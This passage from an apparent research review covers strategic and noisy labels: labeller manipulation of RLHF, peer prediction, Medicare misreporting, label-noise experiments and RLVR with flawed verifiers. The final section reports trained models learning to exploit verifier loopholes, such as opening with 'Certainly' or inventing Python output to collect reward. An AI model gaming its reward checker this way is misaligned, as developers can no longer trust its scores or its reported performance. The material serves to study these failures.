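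Better training also helped the group. The last term in the formula shrinks as the classifier improves, and in the experiments extra passes through the data raised the group's success rate. Randomising some of the other labels helped too, because it weakened the evidence from honest labels that worked against the group. A lender facing both random label errors and a coordinated group would therefore be easier to manipulate than one facing the group alone.

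Coordination is a group's weak point. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, 2025) found that when members carry out the plan inconsistently, a group's success can fall from 100% to just under 60%, and that a group twice as large with four times as much inconsistency can do worse than the smaller one. Groups also face free riding. Hardt and colleagues show that when joining is a burden and outsiders share the benefit, joining is worthwhile only once the group is already large enough to be effective. Both problems are smaller for an organisation that can instruct its staff.

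### Labellers with something to gain

The people who compare answers for RLHF may also want to influence the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues model this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with k labellers who want different things. Each answer has measurable features, such as brevity or warmth, and its value to a labeller is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the weight that labeller gives it. The developer wants a policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers, that gives the labellers the highest average value. The true labels are each labeller's honest preferences, so labellers don't have to be right about the facts.

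Each labeller compares n pairs of answers that the developer has picked in advance. An honest labeller prefers answer a to answer b with probability

e^(value of a) / (e^(value of a) + e^(value of b)),

so small differences in value lead to wavering choices and large ones to consistent choices. A strategic labeller answers as if they had different weights. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by doing this, whatever the others report.

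Existing methods fail that test, as an example with two labellers shows. Suppose the first cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer a has half a unit of each, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. If both labellers are honest, a wins by 1 to 0.75 in total value, and each labeller gets 0.5. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, their reported value for a falls to zero, and b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller's real value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls to zero. A similar lie works against a method that tries to protect the worst-off labeller.

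That lie reduces the group's total value by a quarter. In a second construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeller can destroy almost all of it. In a version with eleven people, ten care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product. Answer a has almost one unit of accuracy and nothing else. Answer b has no accuracy, a hundredth of a unit of product mentions, and almost one unit of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, answer a has a total value of about 10 and answer b has a total value of 0.01.

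Suppose the eleventh labeller pretends to care about bullet points with a weight of 10. Then b wins if its bullet-point score is even slightly higher than a's accuracy score. The liar gains 0.01, while the other ten labellers lose everything. Only the maximum size of the weights and features limits the damage.

Labellers who can only choose between two answers can still exaggerate a preference by choosing very consistently. When two answers differ by one unit of accuracy, an honest labeller with a weight of 1 picks the more accurate one about 73% of the time. A labeller imitating a weight of 10 picks the answer with more bullet points over 99.99% of the time, and the method infers a strong preference from that consistency. More comparisons don't reveal the exaggeration, because the construction already assumes unlimited comparisons from every labeller, which let the method learn the false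 weights exactly.

### The price of removing the incentive to lie

A developer could use a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best attainable total value in the worst case. With ten labellers, that is a loss of at least 90%, and collecting more comparisons from each labeller doesn't reduce it.

The proof treats RLHF as an election in which each possible answer is a candidate. Each labeller values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that a voting rule that doesn't use chance and can select three or more candidates is strategyproof only if it always picks one fixed voter's favourite among the candidates it can select.

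Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite is worth about 1 in total, while the second choice is worth about k. A rule that only chooses between two fixed candidates does no better, since everyone might prefer a third.

Lotteries don't help either. A later version of the theorem shows that a strategyproof lottery must choose at random among rules that either let one labeller decide or pick between two fixed options. Suppose each of k labellers has a different favourite that nobody else wants, but they all share the same second choice from a long list. That second choice is worth about k to them in total, but the lottery hardly ever picks it.

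These are worst cases, and they require labellers who could rank three or more answers in any order. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid part of the problem by having people vote separately on each two-way choice that the model will face. They prove that this is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by voting dishonestly, as long as each person's total value is the sum of their values from the separate choices. Votes don't record how strongly people feel, so labellers can't exaggerate their preferences, but six who barely prefer one answer will outvote four who find it harmful.

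### How the median method works

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable. The method estimates these weights separately for each labeller, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, there is a range of plausible medians. The method is pessimistic because it values each policy under the median in that range least favourable to it, then chooses the policy with the highest value.

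Using the median of the labellers' weights instead of the average removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five labellers give warmth weights of −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. If the last one claims 300 instead of 3, the average jumps from 1.1 to 60.5, but the median stays at 1. That labeller can move the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which would lower it, the opposite of what they want. In the example with eleven people, the median weight is zero on bullet points and 1 on accuracy, so the accurate answer wins whatever the eleventh labeller claims.

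The guarantee assumes the developer can set every feature independently, so that making answers warmer never forces them to be longer or less accurate. Under that assumption, only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. Real answers involve trade-offs between features, which can bring back the incentive to lie.

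If the method knew every labeller's reported weights exactly, no labeller could gain by lying. In practice it has to estimate them, and estimation errors make a small gain possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most a labeller can gain is √(d/n) times a coverage factor, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. More data helps here, since four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The coverage factor is smaller when a labeller's comparisons are informative about every policy the model might end up with. Ordinary RLHF guarantees need good coverage of only the best policy, but a lying labeller could be steering the model towards any policy.

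The loss of average value has two parts, roughly √(d/k) and k√(d/n), again with a coverage factor on the second. The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers, k, grows. The second comes from estimating the weights, and it grows with k unless each labeller also makes more comparisons, n. If the number of labellers doubles, each one has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part level, or eight times as many in total.

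The first part disappears only if people's weights are spread fairly evenly around the average. Suppose 60% of labellers mildly like a trait, with a weight of 1, and 40% strongly dislike it, with a weight of −4. The average weight is −1 but the median is 1, so the method gives the model a trait that makes the group worse off. Recruiting more labellers from the same population makes that outcome more certain.

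The guarantee also covers only one labeller lying at a time. If most labellers agree on the same false report, the median will match it. The median will also be wrong if most labellers sincerely prefer a fluent wrong answer.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the model in training can also shape the preference data it learns from, because it produces the answers that labellers compare.

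### Paying for honest answers

Another approach is to pay labellers in a way that rewards honesty. This is easy when someone can check the answers later, but many labels are opinions or judgements that nobody will check. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts somebody else's.

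Suppose you and another reader see the same chatbot answer, and each of you privately judges it good or bad. The organiser knows from experience that if one reader thinks an answer is good, there is an 80% chance that the other does too, and if one thinks it is bad, there is a 40% chance that the other thinks it is good. The organiser therefore forecasts an 80% chance that the other reader will report "good" when you report "good", and a 40% chance when you report "bad". You receive a dollar minus the square of the forecast's error. If the other reader reports honestly, your average pay is as follows.

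| Your private view | If you report "good" | If you report "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 84 cents | 68 cents |
| Bad | 60 cents | 76 cents |

Lying costs a labeller 16 cents either way, but a labeller who expects to gain more than that per label from steering the model will still lie. To deter lying, the payments have to be large compared with that gain.

The scheme's best-known weakness is that readers can earn more by colluding than by being honest. With the same numbers, if both readers ignore the answer and always report "good", the forecast is always 80%, the outcome is always "good", and each earns 96 cents every time. Honest readers average about 81 cents. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which paid online workers played a simple version of the game. They soon settled on false reports that paid more, while people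 with no incentive to be truthful were more honest. The experiment was a hard test for peer prediction, because honesty took no effort and the workers could see exactly what collusion would earn.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of readers call an answer misleading and the average prediction was 20%, then "misleading" scores well even though it is the minority view. Someone who holds an opinion usually expects it to be more common than other people do, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. The organiser no longer has to know the 80% and 40% figures, but the original scheme assumes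 a large group of people who started from the same beliefs.

Later schemes deal with lazy collusion by using many tasks. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes payments based on mutual information, which measures how much one person's reports reveal about another's. It explains that scrambling or simplifying your reports can only reduce this quantity, so honesty is the best strategy. Two people who always report "good" earn nothing because their reports reveal nothing about each other's.

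However, two people who both report the opposite of what they think still earn full pay. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) notes that, for the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF, a payment scheme without outside knowledge can't distinguish everyone swapping their answers from everyone telling the truth. Its strongest guarantee is that no strategy shared by everyone earns more than honesty, and swapping earns the same. Both cases produce identical data, so collecting more can't show which one occurred.

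Shared errors are probably a bigger problem for labelling than deliberate swaps. If two readers both prefer longer answers, each one's reports predict the other's well, so both earn high rewards under the scheme. They could even agree to judge by length alone, which is quicker than checking facts and produces almost perfect agreement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models by scoring an answer on how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. Honest, informative answers are meant to be better predictors, but models that have learned the same mistake will also predict each other well.

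A few checks by a trusted evaluator may work better than peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares peer prediction with a simpler scheme that sometimes pays a labeller for agreeing with a trusted evaluator and otherwise pays a flat amount. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives with fewer trusted evaluations than a large class of peer-prediction methods, even though those methods could use trusted evaluations too.

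### Measuring misreporting in Medicare

Private Medicare plans attribute the extra diagnoses they record to better care and more thorough screening. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, try to separate real changes from false reports by looking at what happens to the patients. Metastatic cancer, for example, makes a person more likely to die within the year. If a plan records it for patients who don't have it, the link between diagnosis and death should be weaker in the plan's records than in traditional Medicare's.

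Their estimate of the share of reported diagnoses that are false is

(τ′ − τ) / δ′.

Here τ′ is how much the real condition should raise the risk of death among people like those with the diagnosis, estimated from traditional Medicare, and τ is the apparent increase in the private plan's own records. The same estimate for people like those without the diagnosis is δ′, which is needed because any false diagnoses must come from that group. If the condition really raises the risk by 25 percentage points in both groups, but the apparent increase is only 20 points, then 5/25, or 20%, of the reported diagnoses are false.

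This works only if plans may add false diagnoses but never hide real ones, and if they falsify records without regard to the patient's other characteristics. It also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the condition and the risk of death, and that the condition is equally deadly for comparable people in both systems.

Zapzalka and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applicants, using the details of 30,000 real credit-card customers. Some applicants had found jobs, while others lied about having one. The method's estimates stayed close to the true rate of lying regardless of how many applicants had found work. A standard anomaly detector failed because the false records looked plausible.

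The Medicare data covered 166,539 people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan in 2019 and 868,255 who stayed. The estimates adjusted for age, sex, race and the diagnoses on record in 2018, before anyone had moved. About 14.8% of the private plans' reports of metastatic cancer or acute leukaemia appeared to be false (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 24.8%), as did 16.5% of their reports of protein-calorie malnutrition (5.4% to 24.1%). The estimated share of false reports was close to zero for two diagnoses that don't affect payments, which plans have no reason to invent.

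This is good evidence that payment affects what plans report, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Of the eight payment-related diagnoses that were common and deadly enough to test, only four had rates clearly above zero. When Zapzalka and colleagues looked at cancer and leukaemia separately for four large insurers and for all smaller insurers combined, the rate was clearly above zero in two of the five groups.

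The assumption about equal deadliness may also be wrong. A plan that screens more people may find milder cases, which would weaken the link between diagnosis and death just as false diagnoses do. This could make a thorough plan look dishonest.

The diagnoses are features in Medicare's payment formula, though they could also serve as labels. The method estimates what share of them is false, but not which ones are false. It also depends on traditional Medicare's records, which the incentive to exaggerate hasn't affected. The private plans' records alone, however numerous, would not show how many of the diagnoses are real.

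## What have experiments found when more distorted data is added?

If the same process keeps producing the labels, the theory predicts that adding more will help wherever the right label is the most common one and reinforce the mistake wherever it isn't. Testing this requires holding the error process fixed, varying the number of labels and scoring the model on true labels. Most published experiments instead hold the number of cases fixed and vary the share of wrong labels, so they show how much distortion a model can tolerate but not whether more data would help.

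### A hundred random labels for every correct one

The best-known experiment is in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues. They added randomly labelled images to standard collections of correctly labelled ones. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so at that ratio about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. A small neural network trained on this mixture still recognised 91% of the test digits.

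Random labels reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each correct one, the best network reached about 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with five random labels for each correct one, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses about 70% of the time.

In these tests the number of correct labels stayed the same while the number of random ones grew, and accuracy fell much less than most people would have guessed. Rolnick and colleagues then fixed the ratio of random to correct labels and varied the size of the dataset, which is a better test of what more data does. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, or 22,000 labels in total. With fifty, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in total. Given enough data, the networks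 reached similar accuracy at every noise level, and beyond that point extra data added little.

(They reached these totals by reusing images with new random labels. In a check with 2,500 correct labels, fresh images gave essentially the same results.)

These numbers fit the theory surprisingly well. With α random labels for each correct one, the right label's share of the labels exceeds each wrong label's share by 1/(1 + α), which is 1/11 at a ratio of ten and 1/51 at a ratio of fifty. The data needed should grow as the inverse square of that difference, so the network should need about 21 times as much data at the higher ratio, and it needed about 23 times as much.

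Rolnick and colleagues also looked at how label errors cancel during training. A network learns from small batches of examples, and after each batch it is adjusted by the average of the updates computed from those examples. Updates from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point the same way. Larger batches made the network more robust, and in a simulation of an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall at all as the noise increased. Systematic errors wouldn't cancel at any batch size, because their updates also point the same way.

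Rolnick and colleagues also tested biased noise on MNIST, with twenty noisy labels for each correct one. If the noise is spread evenly, the right label makes up about 14% of the labels for each digit and each wrong label about 9.5%. They made some wrong labels increasingly common, until the most common one was as frequent as the right label. They tried favouring the digits that a network confuses most easily, the ones it confuses least easily, and digits picked at random. In all three versions, the network did about as well as under even noise until the right label was barely more common than the most common wrong one.

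Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels only up to the point where a wrong label was as common as the right one, so they never tested a wrong label that was more common, as in world two. Their errors also depended only on the class of the image, so a 4 with a closed top was no more likely to be labeled "9" than any other 4. The result has since been used in arguments about AI alignment, but they assumed that nobody was choosing the errors on purpose.

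### More labels with the same bias

Li and colleagues came much closer to world two. They tested the common advice to collect more data when a model works badly for some group. They used active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases for people to label next.

Their first dataset came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. Li and colleagues supposed that income was a proxy for something else, such as the pay a person's skills deserve. To create true labels for this, they switched randomly chosen low-earning women to "high" until the women's rate matched the men's. The income records were then wrong for roughly 70% of the women whose true label was "high" and right for everyone else, much like the records in world two.

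The second dataset contained 1,471 tweets with real human errors in the labels. About ten crowd workers had judged whether each tweet was offensive. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. They took the true labels from an earlier majority vote among workers who had been told to consider the context.

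Each model started with ten labelled cases, five from each group. The census models then acquired up to 200 more labels, one at a time, and the tweet models acquired 600 more in batches of ten. Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the next case:

- picking at random;
- picking the case that the model was least sure about, which is called uncertainty sampling;
- balancing uncertainty against the expected reduction in the gap between groups;
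- sometimes drawing extra cases from whichever group the model currently served worse;
- doing the same, but taking the most uncertain cases.

The last three are fairness methods, and they didn't solve the problem. On the census data, the method that balanced uncertainty against fairness seemed to work when Li and colleagues scored it on the recorded incomes, because the accuracy gap between men and women shrank. On the true labels, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap widened as labels were added. The model also identified a smaller share of deserving women than of deserving men from the start, and that gap grew too, although on the recorded labels it had closed by about 80 new labels.

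The results for the tweets were similar. Under uncertainty sampling, the recorded accuracy gap approached zero while the true gap grew, to the disadvantage of African American English. The other methods, with or without a fairness goal, showed similar patterns.

When labels are distorted, a fairness method could collect extra data for the wrong group. For example, if a model predicts low income for everybody, its predictions might match the recorded labels for about 90% of women and 67% of men, but the true labels for about 67% of each. Judged by the recorded labels, men look like the group that needs help, so the method collects more labels for them. As the model learns to recognise high-earning men, it becomes more accurate for men than for women, even though men were never at a disadvantage.

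Anyone using the recorded labels to choose among the five methods would also have been misled. On both datasets, uncertainty sampling had the smallest gap on the recorded labels but appeared to have the largest on the true labels.

The census result partly reflects how Li and colleagues built the simulation. They relabelled about a quarter of the low-earning women at random, and no model could predict which ones from their features. Even a model trained on the true labels would probably have become more accurate for men than for women. The tweets are better evidence because people produced both sets of labels. But Li and colleagues deliberately created a worst case by choosing the most biased worker for each tweet, and the "true" labels came from a vote among crowd workers.

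These datasets are also very small. Performance levelled off after about 200 labels in one case and 600 in the other. As in world two, the first labels remove the chance that the model learns the right rule by luck. So "more data makes it worse" applies while the model is still learning the distortion. After that, the theory predicts that the error will stop growing and stay at its floor.

Active learning seeks out hard cases, which people are more likely to mislabel, but this is unlikely to explain what Li and colleagues found, especially as they saw a similar pattern with random picking. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tested the effect of such mislabeling on three standard datasets by comparing errors concentrated on hard cases with errors spread at random. On a breast cancer dataset, concentrated errors reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling over random picking by around one percentage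 point, but the effect didn't hold across the three datasets. Uncertainty sampling never became worse than random picking with up to 30% of labels wrong.

### Reading a curve that goes flat

Larger experiments usually report a scaling curve, which shows how a model's error falls as the training data grows. Random label errors should shift this curve without flattening it, because they only multiply the number of labels needed. Under the rule in *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), a million labels with 40% flipped at random are equivalent to about 40,000 clean ones, and two million are equivalent to about 80,000. Systematic distortion should make the curve level off, because adding more distorted labels is not equivalent to adding any number of clean ones.

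A flat curve can have other causes, however. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on between 32 and a million labels. One task was to recognise false statements, which they made by swapping the answer in a fact from a public database. They measured error as the chance of ranking a random true and false statement the wrong way round, so guessing scores 0.5. For the main type of probe, the curves followed

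error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels, N is the size of the language model in billions of parameters, and B is a constant for each family of models. As D grows, the last term shrinks to zero and only the floor remains.

The error levelled off in every case as more labels were added, even though nobody had deliberately distorted these labels. The level it settled at depended on the language model. With a million labels, the error was 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.056 for one with 72 billion. The smaller model needed about 8,200 labels to bring its error halfway down from that of guessing to its final level, and the larger one needed 240. A larger model could reduce the remaining error when more labels couldn't, so a plateau doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

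If test error falls as more data is added, that doesn't prove the labels are right, because the test labels may share the training labels' bias. Li and colleagues, for example, scored their models on the recorded labels, which had the same bias as the training labels.

Collecting more labels from the same source doesn't usually make the average label more accurate. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) found that the share of wrong labels stayed about the same as a satellite image dataset and a news article dataset grew. Extra data did help an algorithm that tries to correct the labels on the satellite images, where the reduction in wrong labels rose from about 19% to 41%, but it brought no steady improvement on the news articles.

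The closest match to a fixed distortion with a growing dataset is research on synthetic data, which is data generated by another model. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category. It found that when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can stop improving performance. Larger models could make the problem worse. Beyond a certain size they might reduce it, but they didn't remove it entirely.

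Distorting 1% of the labels usually wouldn't change a majority vote, but it can shift a regression model's predictions because the model learns something closer to an average. If 1% of the house prices in a dataset are $100,000 too high, the average is $1,000 too high, whether there are a thousand houses or a billion, so adding more data with the same distortion won't reduce this small error.

Synthetic data doesn't always have this effect. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that language models did not get worse when trained on a mixture of natural text and text that another model had rephrased. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often did harm, especially when the total amount of data was small. How synthetic data differs from real data therefore matters more than its share of the mixture.

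The evidence is more indirect for the reward models used in RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under similar conditions will share biases, that reward models will probably learn these biases, and that a larger dataset won't reliably prevent this. It bases the argument on results from other kinds of supervised learning.

### Human errors at a fixed dataset size

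The remaining experiments vary the errors, not the amount of data. The most encouraging experiment used the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues took DINOv2, a model that had learned image features without any labels, and trained a simple classifier on those features, treating every human label as correct. The table compares the classifier's accuracy on true labels with that of ProMix, a leading method for training on noisy labels.

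| Training labels | Share wrong | Ignoring the errors | ProMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| One worker | about 18% | 98.7–98.8% | 97.4–97.6% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 95.7% | 96.3% |

Doubling the share of wrong labels from 9% to 18% made no visible difference, and even at 40% the simple classifier was wrong on only 4.3% of images. That is about 3 percentage points worse than with one worker's labels, which fits Zhu and colleagues' estimate that the labels are misleading for at most 4% of cases. More images might remove some of this extra error, and some may remain however many are added, but this experiment can't be used to tell how much because every version used the same 50,000 images.

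The learning method made a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues trained a whole neural network from scratch on the noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, which they attribute to overfitting. A simpler classifier trained on good features avoids much of this overfitting. Memorising individual mistakes is a different problem from that of a lender whose records are systematically wrong.

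### When the data records biased decisions

Frank, Gao and Yang (2023) found in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* that machine learning models overreact to news when they predict company earnings, though less than human analysts do. To look for the cause, they generated data for a forecasting model by simulating 200 economies with 1,000 firms each. In one version of the simulation, a third of the firms overreacted to news, and in the other none did.

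A standard test found a statistically significant pattern in the model's errors in 17% of the economies with biased firms, and 58% of those patterns pointed to overreaction. Without biased firms, the figures were 18% and 51%. Frank and colleagues call this an 87.5% fall in overreaction, because the overreaction share fell from eight points above an even split to one point above. But those shares represent roughly 20 of 34 economies and 18 of 36, a difference that could easily be chance, and the average size of the effect was the same with and without biased firms.

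The simulation's labels, which were the earnings that the model learned to predict, were accurate. The bias was in the features, which included the firms' past decisions. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about distorted labels, and it doesn't test the effect of adding more data.

### Consistent mistakes in language models

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another the same false rule produced all the wrong answers to a given type of problem.

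Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the error process could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random and about 49% when they followed a consistent false rule, so in the second case it did not favor the correct solution. When the models wrote their own answers, 53% were correct after training on random errors and 36% after training on consistent ones.

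The gap persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored around 55% to 57% with random errors and 50% with a consistent rule. In another version, the wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. The score fell to about 44%, though this may only mean that the models became less confident in the correct answer. The models did shift toward correct answers with one other consistent rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

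When the false rule was more common than the true one, the models usually preferred the false solution. They did so in 72% of comparisons when the false rule made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov didn't vary the amount of data while holding the errors fixed. But a larger dataset with the same proportions would still contain more examples of the false rule than of the true one.

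## What happens when a language model is trained against a flawed checker?

In world two, collecting more records doesn't change the share of wrong labels, because the borrowers don't change in response to the model. In RLVR, the model writes the answers that the verifier labels, so the share can grow as training reinforces wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Adding data usually means giving the model more problems with the same verifier, which also gives the model more chances to produce such answers.

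### How one false positive changes the training signal

The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group by calculating an advantage, which Gupta and Joshi define (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) as

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, but a flawed verifier also accepts the second.

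| Answer | Reward and advantage, accurate verifier | Reward and advantage, flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1, +1.73 | 1, +1.00 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0, −0.58 | 1, +1.00 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.00 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.00 |

The false positive weakens the push towards the right answer by about 40% and pushes the model just as hard towards a wrong one.

A verifier that accepts wrong answers does more damage on a problem the model can't solve yet. If all four answers are wrong and the verifier rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the verifier accepts one of them, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer would. If it accepts all four, the advantages are zero and the model again learns nothing.

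A mistake in the answer key can do less harm in RLVR than in ordinary supervised training. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12 but the key has 17. Supervised training would push the model towards 17 every time it saw the example. Under GRPO, if the model gives four answers and all are 12, the verifier rejects all four and the example has no effect. The wrong key matters only if the model sometimes answers 17. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) makes this argument for speech recognition, where one model's transcripts serve as labels for another. It calls the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", because training still reinforces the error whenever the model reproduces it. *DE-Venus* (2026) calls a wrong label inactive if the model is unlikely to produce it, and active if it comes from the model's own wrong answers.

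### Random errors and Youden's J

A verifier's true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Youden's J is the difference between them:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If the verifier misjudges the same share ρ of right and wrong answers, J equals 1 − 2ρ, the same as the relative signal strength in world one.

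Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for how GRPO changes p, the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, when the verifier's errors are random. In its simplest form it is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the only term that can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over. The equation also shows that a model can't learn from a problem that it never gets right, because the last term is then zero.

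Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with a perfect verifier, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, and 13.4% with a J of 0. With a J of −0.1, it fell to 0.16%.

Two verifiers with the same J of 0.3 led to different results. The model reached 16.0% accuracy when trained with a strict verifier, which rejected 70% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. It reached 14.6% with a lenient verifier, which accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones. Given the model's starting accuracy, about 83% of the answers the lenient verifier accepted at first would have been wrong.

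Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Their experiment supports the threshold at zero better than it supports this conclusion, because the noisy runs were still behind when the experiment ended after 1,410 training steps. Many developers also penalize the model for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a point that depends on J, so random errors can lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

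Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random errors in the reward affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for some groups of answers. Inverting up to 20% of groups left the average score on held-out problems within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. Inverting 30% lowered the score by about 2 points, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially. The evaluation used only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger. The confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

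Inverting a whole group's results is fairly mild noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if each group has a 20% chance of being inverted, the average signal is 60% as strong but still points the right way. Errors in individual answers seem to do more harm. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of answers separately, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they inverted 10% of groups, though they ran the individual version only twice. A likely reason is that four wrong answers still get equal rewards, and so produce no signal, when the whole group is inverted, whereas inverting just one makes it look like the group's only correct answer.

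Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors every time, so the model couldn't learn to cause them. They also used a language model as a judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The trained model reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% as the judge's scores rose.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

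Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied these errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems and four answers to each, so longer runs used more data. Because a program can calculate the right answers exactly, they could add chosen errors to the verifier and still track the model's true accuracy. The table shows how often the models answered 500 new problems correctly.

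| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
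| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call these outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. With the other false positives, the models either stopped improving too early or lost nearly all their ability at the task.

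False negatives are less harmful than false positives because they don't reward wrong answers. A model that gets no reward for right answers in one format can still earn it with right answers in another. In one extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic. But if the verifier rejects every answer to some type of problem, changing the format doesn't help, and the model learns nothing from those problems.

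A false positive rewards the model for a wrong answer. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled.

### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

The models adapted their answers to the rewarded words rather than just inserting them. With "Certainly" as the trigger, they opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote something like a Python program and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. Both kinds of answer earned full reward.

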